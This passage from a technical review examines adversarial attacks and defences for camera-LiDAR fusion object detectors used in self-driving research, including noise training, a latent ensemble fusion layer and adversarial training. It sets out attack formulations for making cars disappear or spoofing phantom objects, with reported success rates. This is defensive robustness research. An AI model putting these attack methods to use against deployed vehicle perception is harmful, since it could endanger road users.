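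It also isn't possible to solve for g₁ and g₂ in a deep network as in the linear case. Kim and Ghosh note that it is hard to know which parts of an input carry shared information and which weights are free to move, and that perfect clean accuracy becomes a goal instead of a constraint. Training can also change the features, so the division into private and shared parts may change too. NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the approach would extend to more than two sources or to sources with other kinds of dependence, and one observed that the proposed training algorithms had no proof of convergence or bound on the loss.

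## Training against noise on one sensor, then attacking the result

A developer can't calculate the best split of shared weight inside a deep network, but can train the network to keep its MAXSSN loss low. Kim and Ghosh tried this on the detector AVOD, using random noise rather than attacks. Two years later, Park, Liu and colleagues (*Sensor Adversarial Traits*, 2021) computed attacks on AVOD's camera image and tested them on the original detector and on versions trained with Kim and Ghosh's methods. Both studies used KITTI, with about 3,700 frames for training and 3,800 for validation.

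### Two ways of training on noise

Both of Kim and Ghosh's methods alternate between clean and corrupted data. Every second training step uses an ordinary frame, to keep accuracy on clean data from falling. In the main method, TRAINSSN (SSN stands for single-source noise), the other steps work like this:

1. Take a frame, add noise to the image only, run the network and record the loss.
2. Take the same frame, add noise to the point cloud only, run the network and record the loss.
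3. Adjust the weights to reduce whichever loss is larger.

Suppose the noisy image gives a loss of 0.8 and the noisy point cloud gives 1.5. The update uses only the larger loss, from the point cloud. Once the LiDAR loss falls below the image loss, the updates switch to the image loss. Finding the larger loss takes one run of the network per sensor, but the compute-heavy gradient calculation happens only once.

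Ku and colleagues trained AVOD on one frame at a time, and Kim and Ghosh kept the original settings. TRAINSSN therefore picks the worse sensor separately for each frame, whereas the linear analysis averaged over scenes before picking.

TRAINSSNALT, which needs less computation, cycles through a noisy image, a clean frame, a noisy point cloud and another clean frame instead of looking for the maximum. Each sensor is noisy for 30,000 of AVOD's 120,000 training steps, however well the network copes with the noise. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why this should work if it ignores the maximum. Kim and Ghosh suggest that training changes every weight in the network, so the features can adapt, and that an indirect approach may be enough with only two sensors.

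For comparison, they also trained AVOD by the standard method, which adds noise to both sensors at once.

### A fusion layer that can keep the sensors apart

AVOD averages image and LiDAR features element by element, so channel 5 of one always mixes with channel 5 of the other. Kim and Ghosh point out that this presumes the two channels carry the same kind of information. Their replacement, the latent ensemble layer, stacks the channels from both sensors and computes each output channel as a weighted sum:

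$$\hat z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w^{(j)}_k z_k\Big)$$

Here zₖ is channel k of the stack, the weights w are learned separately for each output channel j, and φ replaces negative values with zero. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them toward zero, so each output channel depends on only a few inputs.

In AVOD's second stage, each sensor supplies 32 channels, so the layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 weights to learn. Apart from φ, the plain mean is the special case in which output channel j has a weight of ½ on channel j of each sensor and zero on all other channels. The new layer can instead compute an output channel from the LiDAR alone. An attacker who changes only the image can't affect that channel, so the later layers still receive some clean evidence.

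The layer's weights stay the same from scene to scene, so it cannot reduce the influence of a sensor that has gone bad. Kim and Ghosh hoped that φ would make the layer partly adaptive. One NeurIPS reviewer found the layer reasonable but not very novel. It failed in a later test with three inputs.

### Results under noise

Kim and Ghosh added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value or to every LiDAR point coordinate. The standard deviation was about 191 levels (0.75 × 255) for pixels and 15 cm (0.75 × 0.2 m) for coordinates. The image noise is so large that, if the software clips the results to the valid range, about half the values in a mid-grey area turn into 0 or 255. The LiDAR noise is larger than the 10 cm cells of AVOD's bird's-eye-view grid, so many points end up in the wrong cell.

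The table gives their 3D average precision for cars that KITTI grades as easy to detect. minAP is the lower of the two scores measured with noise on one sensor, and maxDiffAP is the difference between them.

| Training | Mean fusion: clean | minAP | maxDiffAP | New layer: clean | minAP | maxDiffAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.41 | 47.41 | 26.70 | 77.79 | 61.97 | 3.75 |
| Noise on both sensors | 75.96 | 61.53 | 14.48 | 75.00 | 74.24 | 1.54 |
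| TRAINSSN | 76.28 | 71.65 | 3.71 | 74.25 | 68.16 | 4.61 |
| TRAINSSNALT | 77.46 | 71.66 | 5.55 | 76.04 | 68.63 | 4.65 |

With two sensors, adding maxDiffAP to minAP gives the score with noise on the less vulnerable sensor. The original AVOD scored 47.41 with noise on one sensor and 74.11 with noise on the other, so nearly all of its vulnerability was to noise on one sensor. Kim and Ghosh do not report which one.

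For AVOD with its usual averaging, the results fit the linear model well. The original detector lost 29 points with noise on one sensor. TRAINSSN recovered 24 of them, while training with noise on both sensors recovered only 14. TRAINSSNALT did as well as TRAINSSN on easy cars but not on moderately difficult ones, where its minAP was 57.61 against TRAINSSN's 62.14. Without any noise training, the new layer raised minAP to 61.97, about as much as training the averaging detector with noise on both sensors did.

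Other results fit the linear model less well. With the new layer, training on noise in both sensors gave the best minAP for easy cars, but TRAINSSN did better on moderate ones (60.39 against 58.25). Kim and Ghosh also tested the averaging detectors with noise in both sensors. The detector trained on this condition scored 61.26, while the TRAINSSN detector scored 69.33. In the linear model, the detector trained on joint noise should score higher. Kim and Ghosh attribute its lower score to corrupted feature extraction combined with the limits of averaging.

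They also tried a version of AVOD that concatenates the two sets of features, which is the closest match to the linear model. Without noise training, it was the most fragile, with a minAP of 31.23. They then retrained only the fusion layers and the layers after them. Training with noise on both sensors raised minAP to 68.21, compared with 64.39 for TRAINSSN and 44.25 for TRAINSSNALT. So whether the MAXSSN loss was the better training objective depended on how the network joined its features.

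The linear analysis leaves out the feature extractors, which also matter. When Kim and Ghosh froze the extractors in the averaging version, TRAINSSN reached 62.46 instead of 71.65, so more than a third of its gain came from changes to the features.

Kim and Ghosh also tested a more realistic corruption, keeping only 16 of the LiDAR's 64 lasers or blacking out three of every four rows of the image. The LiDAR case matters commercially because LiDARs with fewer lasers are cheaper. For AVOD with the new layer, TRAINSSN raised minAP on easy cars from 61.70 to 73.33, the best result of the three training methods. But they trained separate detectors for this test. They always tested a noise-trained detector on the kind of corruption used in its training, so their results give little evidence of how it would perform under other kinds.

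### The cost in clean accuracy

Kim and Ghosh write that their training preserves performance on clean data, with only a small decrease for moderate cars in the bird's-eye view. But in their results for moderate cars, TRAINSSN lowered 3D average precision from 72.74 to 67.10 and bird's-eye-view precision from 86.49 to 79.60. The scores for easy and hard cars changed by less than half a point. A NeurIPS reviewer objected to the claim because of the decreases for moderate cars. In a footnote, Kim and Ghosh call the loss a minor trade-off for the added robustness.

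The drop is unlikely to be just chance variation in training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Crafting Adversarial Examples on 3D Object Detection Sensor Fusion Models*, Park, Chen and Mao tested five copies of AVOD and got a mean score of 72.76 for moderate cars, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The drop of 5.64 points is about nine times that standard deviation.

The scoring method may exaggerate its size, though. At the time, KITTI's official average precision was the mean precision at only eleven recall levels. A detector whose recall slips just below one of these levels can lose up to nine points at once. That would explain why the moderate score fell so far while the easy and hard scores barely moved. It would also explain why most scores in the repeated noise tests have a margin of error of a few tenths of a point, but a few have one of about 3 points. The scoring method may also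 exaggerate the gaps of five or six points between training methods.

### Attacking the image

Park and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the network but let it change only the image. They chose AVOD because it processes data from both sensors together. Some other detectors search the image for objects first and use LiDAR data only where they found something, so any attack that fools the image stage defeats the whole system.

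Their disappearance attack looks for a change δ to the image w that minimises

$$\sum_{b \in B} C(w+\delta, b) \;+\; \kappa \, D(w+\delta, w)$$

B is the set of boxes that AVOD might draw around the target, and C is its confidence in each box. D is the straight-line (L2) distance between the attacked image and the original. If κ is too large, the attack barely changes the image and the car stays detected, but a κ that is too small changes the image more than necessary. Park and colleagues find a suitable value by binary search.

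The distortion penalty keeps changes small but, unlike the budget in PGD, does not cap them, so the success rates do not measure leverage at any particular budget.

The set B causes a practical problem. A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for one car, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it. In AVOD, an overlap of about 1% is enough for a box to be deleted. The deleted boxes still matter, because one of them will appear if the attack removes only the box that was kept. Park and colleagues did not let their attacker alter non-maximum suppression.

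They solved the problem greedily. Suppose AVOD has three boxes for a car, with confidences of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.60, and shows only the first. The attack lowers that box's confidence until it drops below 0.94 and the second box replaces it. It then attacks the second box, and continues until no box for the car exceeds the detection threshold. Unless restricted, this procedure removes every detected car in the scene. To remove only certain cars, the attacker applies a mask and attacks several of the top boxes together.

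Park and colleagues targeted the second stage because this required less distortion than suppressing the proposal for a car in the first stage, which would also have made the car disappear.

The spoofing attack tries to make AVOD detect an object that isn't there. It reverses the sign of the loss so that confidence rises. The fake object has to pass both stages of the detector, so the attack needs a term for each:

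$$L_{\text{spoof}} = L_{\text{proposal}} + \alpha L_{\text{second stage}}$$

Park and colleagues gave the proposal term much more weight. They also assumed that the defender discards any candidate box that contains no LiDAR points, as AVOD already does. A fake car can therefore appear only where the laser has hit something.

They ran the attacks on 3,000 KITTI frames containing 10,920 vehicles and 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists that AVOD had detected. Counting only detected objects avoids the inflated success rates that Chandorkar and colleagues criticized. The disappearance attack succeeded on 94.17% of the vehicles and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists. The spoofing attack succeeded 89.1% of the time for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists.

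Spoofing succeeded almost as often as disappearance, but it took much larger changes to the image. The median distortion per pixel was about 0.28 for disappearance and more than 1.3 for spoofing. Park and colleagues don't give a unit, so only the ratio, nearly five to one, is informative.

They also computed a single patch to paste onto any vehicle. AVOD can't process several frames at once, so they updated the patch one frame at a time, going through the whole set 25 times. The patch hid 64.03% of vehicles, while patches of random noise in the same places hid none. They seem to have optimised and scored the patch on the same frames, so its effect on other vehicles is unknown. The patch was also purely digital, and no one printed it to test it on a real car.

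### A LiDAR-reliant detector that fails through its camera

Park and colleagues found that AVOD depends mainly on its LiDAR, despite the high success rates of attacks on its camera. They paired every image from 600 scenes with every point cloud, which gave 360,000 combinations. They counted an object as correctly identified if AVOD drew a box where the LiDAR scene had one. AVOD correctly identified 91% of the objects, even though the image showed a different street. Of the boxes it drew, 19% matched no real object.

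The same test in the earlier workshop paper used 30 scenes, and AVOD found 81 of 107 objects, or 76%. It also drew seven boxes that matched nothing in the LiDAR scene, only two of which surrounded a vehicle in the image. The gap between 76% and 91% is unexplained, but both tests suggest that AVOD takes object positions mostly from the LiDAR. Ku and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. When they removed the image from the proposal stage, average precision stayed at 74.1 for cars but fell for pedestrians and cyclists.

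In a second test, Park and colleagues blanked out one sensor at a time and measured average precision on moderate cars:

| Input | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | 72.76 |
| Image filled with 0 (black) | 59.52 |
| Image filled with 125 (grey) | 40.08 |
| Image filled with 255 (white) | 25.11 |
| LiDAR input filled with 0 | 0.002 |

The last row understates the camera's contribution. AVOD discards candidate boxes that contain no LiDAR points, so when the LiDAR input is empty, almost no boxes remain, whatever the image shows.

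The three rows for blank images help to explain why the attack works. These images contain no information about the scene, so a detector that could ignore a useless image would score the same on all three. AVOD loses 13 points with a black image and 48 with a white one, so an image can do more harm than simply failing to help. These figures also mean that either sensor could have been the weak one in Kim and Ghosh's noise tests.

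Some invented numbers show how reliance on LiDAR and vulnerability through the camera fit together. Suppose AVOD reports a car when the average of an image feature and a LiDAR feature exceeds 0.3:

| Image | Image feature | LiDAR feature | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Detected |
| Image of an empty road | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Detected |
| Attacked image | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Missed |

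The image feature varies too little across ordinary images to change the outcome, so the detector follows the LiDAR in a swap test. An attacker can push the feature to values that no ordinary image produces. The swap test measures the camera's normal influence, while the attack measures the most influence a chosen image can have.

Park and colleagues state that attacking the LiDAR alone would be easier, because AVOD depends on it more. They report no such attack, partly for this reason and partly because they considered physical attacks on a camera more realistic.

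Wang and colleagues ran the missing test on 118 KITTI frames. They found AVOD very vulnerable to attacks on either sensor, and more so to attacks on the LiDAR. For this reason, they halved the LiDAR attack budget from 0.3 m to 0.15 m when they later trained AVOD on attacks. They suggest that the bird's-eye-view grid passes on every shift of a point, while projecting and interpolating points to make a depth map smooths out some of the shift. However, a point that moves sideways within its cell leaves the grid unchanged.

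Their result supports Park and colleagues, but a ranking of the two sensors still depends on how one compares changes to the image, measured in pixel levels, with changes to the LiDAR points, measured in metres. The ranking may also depend on the detector, since *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) attributes successful attacks on fusion detectors mainly to image features.

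### Attacking the noise-trained detectors

Park and colleagues then tested both image attacks against AVOD trained in four other ways. The success rates were:

| Training | Disappearance | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Original AVOD | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Images with fog, snow and other distortions | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MAXSSN | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MAXSSN with the latent ensemble layer | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial training | 0.63 | 0.51 |

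MAXSSN training raised the share of objects that survived the disappearance attack only from 6% to 13%, or to 20% with the new layer. Even with that layer, the detector lost four out of five objects, so it was not secure. With adversarial training, using a method designed for image detectors, 37% survived.

The new layer worked especially well against spoofing, cutting the success rate to less than half and doing better than adversarial training. Park and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps some of the layer's channels depend only on the LiDAR. A fake car may need support from most channels, including those the attacker can't reach, while hiding a real car may take only strong contrary evidence in a few. Nobody has tested this explanation.

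All of the specialised defences lowered scores on clean data. Park and colleagues report that average precision fell for both MAXSSN detectors and after adversarial training, but they do not say by how much. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on image attacks lowered AVOD's clean score for cars from 0.744 to 0.685.

The success rates may also understate the benefit. The attack had no fixed budget, so it could make up for a stronger defence by distorting the image more. If MAXSSN training doubled the distortion an attacker needed, the success rate might hardly change. Park and colleagues give distortion figures only for the original detector.

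The workshop paper tried a much simpler defence, which reduced the image to two bits per colour value, or four shades. This recovered 46 of 81 hidden vehicles but lowered clean average precision from 73 to 67.65. The attacks were computed without the defence in place, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

### Why training on noise leaves room for attacks

In the linear model, noise shifted the score far less than an attack of the same strength because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar gap exists for nonlinear classifiers. If a classifier takes d numbers as input and the boundary between its classes is fairly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest successful attack to change the answer. A KITTI image contains about 1.4 million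 colour values, so the noise would have to be nearly 1,200 times as large. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest successful attack.

The same geometry shows how little protection a low error rate under noise provides. For a linear classifier, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the distance from an image to its nearest error as

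$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate under that noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In their example, the images have 3,072 values, σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong. A typical noisy image lies 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million would raise that distance only to about 0.48, which is still less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy image.

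Kim and Ghosh's image noise was far stronger, but the formula still allows a small attack to succeed. If a linear detector withstood noise with σ = 191 levels in 99% of trials, the nearest error would be at a Euclidean distance of about 445 levels, ignoring clipping. Spread over 1.4 million colour values, that is a typical change of less than 0.4 of a level per value. A detector could therefore miss a car after a change too small for anyone to see, even if it can handle images that look like television static.

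AVOD isn't linear, so these numbers give only a rough scale. But Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks for image classification came close to the linear prediction. They also found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each improved resistance to both noise and attacks, though each method worked better than the other against the kind of perturbation it trained on. Park and colleagues' disappearance results follow the same pattern, since MAXSSN training helped a little and adversarial training helped more.

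Noise training can also shift weight to the sensor that is easier to attack, a risk already visible in the linear model. If the LiDAR was the weaker sensor in Kim and Ghosh's noise tests, TRAINSSN may have made AVOD rely more on its camera, the input that Park and colleagues attacked. Checking this would require attacking each sensor separately before and after the training, which neither study did.

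## Fusion against single-sensor detectors, and adversarial training that backfires

Wang and colleagues did attack each sensor separately before and after training, but they trained on attacks instead of noise. They also asked whether a fusion detector withstands an attack on one sensor better than a detector that has only that sensor. They released the study in 2020 and presented it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in January 2022.

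### Four detectors from one design

Published fusion detectors usually differ from published camera detectors in many ways besides the extra sensor, so a comparison would be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues therefore built all four of their detectors from YOLOv4. They chose 2D detection, in which the network draws flat boxes on the image, because a camera-only network can also do it.

| Detector | Input | Structure | Clean mAP on Waymo |
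|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 3 colour and 2 LiDAR channels | One network for all five channels | 0.361 |
| Late fusion | 3 colour and 2 LiDAR channels | Two feature extractors, joined before the final part | 0.350 |
| Image only | 3 colour channels | One network | 0.322 |
| Depth only | 2 LiDAR channels | One network | 0.238 |

The first LiDAR channel is a depth map. Laser points land on only some of its pixels, so the software fills each empty pixel with the depth of the nearest point. The second channel, the distance map, records how far each pixel is from the point whose depth it copied. If the nearest point to a pixel is 6 pixels away and has a depth of 20 m, the pixel holds 20 in the first channel and 6 in the second.

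The attacker can change these channels only by moving the laser points, and the software recomputes both maps at every PGD step. Moving a point 0.3 m closer changes the depth from 20 m to 19.7 m in every pixel that copies it. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, moving the point 0.3 m sideways shifts it by 30 pixels in the image, so different pixels copy its depth. Sideways moves can therefore distort a car's outline in the depth map, even though they barely change its distance.

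For both sensors, the attack increases the part of the loss that measures errors in the boxes' position and size. It can succeed without hiding a car, because a badly placed box counts as a miss. The attacker changes either the whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars.

Most image detectors start from weights learned on a large collection of photographs. Wang and colleagues instead trained the Waymo detectors from scratch, because they feared that such weights would make the fusion detectors favour the camera and ignore the LiDAR. They trained on a tenth of the dataset's training frames, about 16,000, using only the front camera, and tested on the first frame of each of the 202 validation sequences.

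### Attacks on the cleanly trained detectors

Wang and colleagues plotted mAP against the attack budget, and the fusion detectors did better than the single-sensor detectors in all four comparisons. Under image attacks, the gain was largest for early fusion, which was much more robust than the image-only detector when the attacker could change every pixel. Under LiDAR attacks, both fusion detectors were far more accurate than the depth-only detector at the start and remained so as the budget grew.

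These networks could do most of the task without LiDAR, which makes the result for LiDAR attacks less impressive. Adding LiDAR to the camera raised clean mAP by only 0.039 with early fusion and 0.028 with late fusion. Kim and Ghosh had already remarked that 2D detectors rely heavily on the colour image. On KITTI, early fusion was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks, and Wang and colleagues suspect it used the LiDAR even less there than on Waymo.

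The image-attack result is better evidence that fusion helps. These detectors depend mostly on the camera, yet the early-fusion detector kept more of its accuracy than the image-only one, even though the attacker had access to the clean LiDAR data when computing the perturbation.

Early fusion was also much more robust than late fusion to full-image attacks, but the difference was almost negligible for the other three attacks. Wang and colleagues don't explain the advantage, and they compared only one design of each kind.

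They also tried black-box attacks, computing a perturbation on one detector and applying it to another. These did less damage than white-box attacks on images, but on LiDAR the two were about equally ineffective. This makes the LiDAR results suspect, because an attacker who knows the network's weights should do better than one who doesn't. Either the detectors used the LiDAR too little for any attack to matter, or the gradients through the interpolated depth map were too poor to guide the white-box attack. In the second case, the LiDAR curves overstate the detectors' robustness.

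### Adversarial training on one sensor

Adversarial training replaces the usual training loss with the loss under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_i}\; L\big(f(\dots, x_i + m_i \odot \delta_i, \dots; \theta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack on source i, restricted by the mask mᵢ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked frames. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 2 pixel levels for images and 0.3 m for LiDAR. Computing a full PGD attack for every training frame is slow, so they used the method from *Fast is better than free* (2020) by Wong, Rice and Kolter, which starts from a random perturbation within the budget and takes a single FGSM step. They trained for 25 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the clean detectors.

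Training on full-image attacks reduced early fusion's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to those same attacks, except at budgets so large that every detector did badly. Late fusion became more robust, but only to full-image attacks.

Training on attacks inside car boxes did little to improve robustness to either kind of image attack, but it did less harm than training on full-image attacks. The resulting detectors were almost as robust to full-image attacks and much more robust to car-box attacks.

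The image-only detector responded more normally to adversarial training. Full-image training made it more robust to full-image attacks with budgets up to about 5 levels. After adversarial training, fusion lost most of its advantage over the image-only detector under car-box attacks. The paper's conclusion that fusion models are more robust both before and after adversarial training is therefore too general.

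Training on LiDAR attacks worked better. Early fusion became clearly more robust to full-LiDAR attacks, whether the training attacks covered the whole point cloud or only the points inside car boxes. Its clean mAP fell to 0.301 with whole-cloud training and 0.338 with car-box training. Late fusion's clean scores were similar, at 0.295 and 0.331. But when the attacker could move only the points inside car boxes, the original detectors were more robust than any of the adversarially trained ones.

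### Harm to the other sensor

Training a detector against attacks on one sensor also usually made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other, a side effect Wang and colleagues call a cross-channel externality. Detectors trained on full-image attacks scored much lower under LiDAR attacks than the original detectors did. Training on LiDAR attacks usually lowered scores under image attacks too, though by less. The exception was the late fusion detector trained on LiDAR attacks inside car boxes, which withstood image attacks as well as the original.

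Their measure of the harm, however, mixes lower accuracy on clean data with sensitivity to the attack. An early-fusion detector that scores 0.200 on clean data should score no higher under a LiDAR attack, so its curve starts far below the original's even if it is no more sensitive to the LiDAR. Suppose a LiDAR attack lowers the original detector's score from 0.361 to 0.300 and the trained one's from 0.200 to 0.150. The trained detector is far less accurate under attack, but the attacker's leverage has fallen from 0.061 to 0.050. The attacked score matters more when choosing a detector for a car, but leverage is the better measure of whether training shifted the network's reliance from one sensor to the other.

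KITTI offers a cleaner test, because adversarial training cost less accuracy there. The table gives clean mAP for the YOLOv4 detectors on 118 KITTI frames:

| Training | Image only | Depth only | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.441 | 0.323 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Full-image attacks | 0.346 | – | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| Image attacks inside car boxes | 0.380 | – | 0.441 | 0.422 |
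| Full-LiDAR attacks | – | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| LiDAR attacks inside car boxes | – | 0.274 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Full attacks on both sensors | – | – | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| Attacks on both inside car boxes | – | – | 0.446 | 0.428 |

On KITTI, early fusion lost 14% of its clean mAP after full-image training, compared with 45% on Waymo. The image-only detector lost 22%, so the loss isn't limited to fusion. Wang and colleagues report that the robustness results were mostly the same on both datasets, including the harm to the other sensor. This harm can therefore occur without as large a loss of clean accuracy as on Waymo.

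They also trained AVOD, a 3D detector with a quite different structure, on attacks. Training on attacks against either sensor slightly increased robustness to attacks on that sensor and reduced robustness to attacks on the other, so only the harm to the other sensor reappeared. Park and colleagues' adversarially trained AVOD also withstood image attacks better than the original. In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can make a detector robust to attacks on one sensor by training on that sensor, which seems to conflict with the main text. The claim that such training makes the same sensor less safe is based on the results from the YOLOv4 detectors.

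### Training on both sensors

Attacking both sensors during training removed some of these problems. On Waymo, early fusion became modestly more robust than the original model to full-image and full-LiDAR attacks. Late fusion still did worse than its original model under image attacks, and every jointly trained fusion detector did worse than the original when the attacker moved only LiDAR points inside car boxes. With AVOD, joint training gave about the same robustness to LiDAR attacks as training against those attacks alone, and far better robustness to image attacks.

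Among the joint methods, training on attacks inside car boxes almost always gave the best results, even when the attacker could change the whole image or point cloud. On KITTI, it also lowered both fusion detectors' scores on clean data less than any other adversarial training did, including training on either sensor alone. Early fusion's score fell from 0.478 to 0.446. The differences are small for a test set of 118 frames, but this version is probably the best starting point for a developer who wants to use adversarial training on such a detector.

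Wang and colleagues credit Kim and Ghosh with proposing joint training as a remedy. Their introduction says that Kim and Ghosh's tests with Gaussian noise on AVOD showed that joint training works and that single-sensor training may be ineffective. This is wrong for AVOD's usual averaging layers, with which Kim and Ghosh got better results from single-sensor training, where one sensor is corrupted at a time. Kim and Ghosh's argument for joint training comes from a separate, untested analysis of attacks on logistic regression.

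The mistake matters because "single-sensor training" means different things in the two papers. Kim and Ghosh corrupted the camera and the LiDAR in turn, so their detector learned to cope with both. Wang and colleagues attacked only one sensor throughout training. Their results show that leaving one sensor unattacked during training is risky, but not what would happen if a developer alternated between attacking the camera and the LiDAR at each step, or always attacked whichever sensor gave the larger loss.

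### Did the network shift its reliance?

The most natural explanation of the harm to the other sensor is that the network learns to rely less on the attacked one. The linear model with private weights of 1 and 3 and a shared weight of 4 predicts this. If training starts from the even split and attacks only source 1, it moves all the shared weight to source 2. The drop from an attack then shrinks from 3 to 1 for source 1 and grows from 5 to 7 for source 2.

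This happened to AVOD, and it also fits the LiDAR-trained YOLOv4 detectors under full-input attacks. But it can't explain why early fusion became more vulnerable to image attacks after training on them, because a network that relied less on the camera should have become more robust to those attacks.

A network that ignored the camera completely would be immune to image attacks, and the depth-only detector shows that it could reach a clean mAP of 0.238 on Waymo. Early fusion trained on full-image attacks scored only 0.200 and was still vulnerable through the camera. Because training ended at a worse solution than ignoring the camera, something must have gone wrong in the optimisation, beyond any shift in reliance between the sensors.

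LiDAR training shows the same pattern more mildly. With full-LiDAR attacks on Waymo, both fusion detectors scored below the image-only detector's 0.322. On KITTI, all four LiDAR-trained fusion detectors scored below the image-only detector's 0.441. For a developer concerned only about LiDAR attacks, removing the LiDAR would have been safer than adversarial training and would have left the detectors more accurate in nearly every case. But it would also have removed the protection that fusion gives against image attacks.

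### Did it overfit to the attack?

Wang and colleagues blame what they call adversarial overfitting. They argue that an attacker who can change every pixel is unrealistically strong, and that training against one makes a network too cautious. In their example, a late-fusion detector trained on full-image attacks draws a very large box around a car, even on a clean image.

Oversized boxes would explain part of the drop in clean mAP. If a predicted box is centred on a car but is 40% too wide and 40% too tall, the true box fills only 51% of it, which is below the 70% overlap that KITTI requires for cars. The car would then count as missed and the box as a false alarm, even though the network had found the car. The attack targets box positions, so it makes sense that training would affect the boxes in particular. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the loss came from bad boxes and how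 much from missed objects.

Overfitting explains only half of the evidence. It would account for early fusion doing badly on clean images and on other attacks after training on full-image attacks. But a detector that had overfitted to full-image attacks should do well against them, and early fusion did not.

Full-image and car-box training also differ in both the location and the strength of the perturbation. With the same budget of 2 levels, a full-image attack is stronger because it controls more pixels. If car boxes covered 5% of an image, it would control twenty times as many. A full-image attack with a smaller budget might therefore have trained the detector just as well as the car-box attack. Wang and colleagues used only one training budget per sensor for YOLOv4, so we can't tell whether location or strength mattered.

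Car-box training perturbs exactly the regions that contain cars, so the network could learn to find cars by looking for the perturbation. This shortcut probably doesn't explain the method's success, because a network that relied on it should fail when the perturbation covers the whole image or is absent. Joint car-box training did well under full-input attacks, and car-box training preserved clean accuracy better than full-input training.

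In a side experiment, they trained early fusion on image perturbations computed for the image-only detector, which should be weaker against early fusion than perturbations computed for it directly. Clean accuracy still fell severely, which suggests that excessive attack strength is not the only cause.

### Was one-step training to blame?

Fast adversarial training can teach a network to resist the one-step attack it sees in training while leaving it defenceless against PGD. *Fast is better than free* calls this catastrophic overfitting and describes PGD accuracy suddenly dropping to 0% on the training data. In an experiment on small photographs in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around the thirteenth pass through the data, when accuracy under FGSM jumped and accuracy under PGD collapsed. The random starting point helps to prevent this,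 but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even methods with added noise suffer from it at larger budgets.

The YOLOv4 results don't look like this. The network in the 2021 experiment trained with a budget of 8 pixel levels, four times what Wang and colleagues used. The same one-step recipe made their image-only detector more robust to PGD. Early fusion trained on image attacks also scored slightly better than the original at very large budgets, where a network with no resistance to PGD would have scored near zero. Comparing the trained detectors' scores under FGSM and PGD, or repeating the training with several attack steps, would settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

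The rest of the training recipe is a more likely cause. The training formula contains no clean frames, whereas Kim and Ghosh used a clean frame in every second step to protect clean accuracy. The Waymo detectors also started with little prior training. On KITTI, where full-image training reduced early fusion's clean accuracy much less, each YOLOv4 detector started from weights that Wang and colleagues had already trained on Waymo. They tried a longer schedule on Waymo, which didn't improve robustness, but they don't say whether clean accuracy recovered.

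Later work on image detectors supports the suspicion about training from scratch. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that a detector's feature extractor needs training on attacked images from a large classification dataset before it trains on detection. Earlier methods had added attacks only during detection training. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to avoid pretraining, since they wanted both sensors to start on equal terms, but their results may therefore reflect the effects of adversarial training with limited data more than those of fusion.

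### How far the findings carry over

The Waymo results come from 202 test frames and have no margins of error, so the small differences in clean accuracy mean little. Early fusion's lead over late fusion, 0.361 to 0.350, could easily be chance, although the four detectors ranked in the same order on KITTI. The drop to 0.200 is too large to dismiss as chance.

The choice of 2D detection is a more serious limit. It allowed the comparison with a camera-only detector, but it also made the LiDAR a minor source of information. A 3D detector has more reason to use the LiDAR because it has to judge distance, and AVOD was more vulnerable through its LiDAR than through its camera. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes attacks with simulated objects on two newer 3D detectors, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. When only one sensor received the altered object, the LiDAR attack did more harm to BEVFusion, while the camera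 attack did more harm to DeepInteraction. The side effects of training on one sensor may also vary between detectors.

Recent studies are similar to the experiment but do not repeat it. Zhou and colleagues left early fusion out of their camera–radar tests because the code for such systems was not public. They recommend attack-aware training but did not test it.

The closest parallel is *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier for video, audio and text with four versions of one-step adversarial training. One of them, FGSM-RS, is the method that Wang and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of samples that the classifier got right both before and during a strong PGD attack on the features from all three inputs:

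| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on all inputs equally | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Attack on video only | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Attack weighted toward the weakest input | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Equal attack plus a penalty on gradients | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

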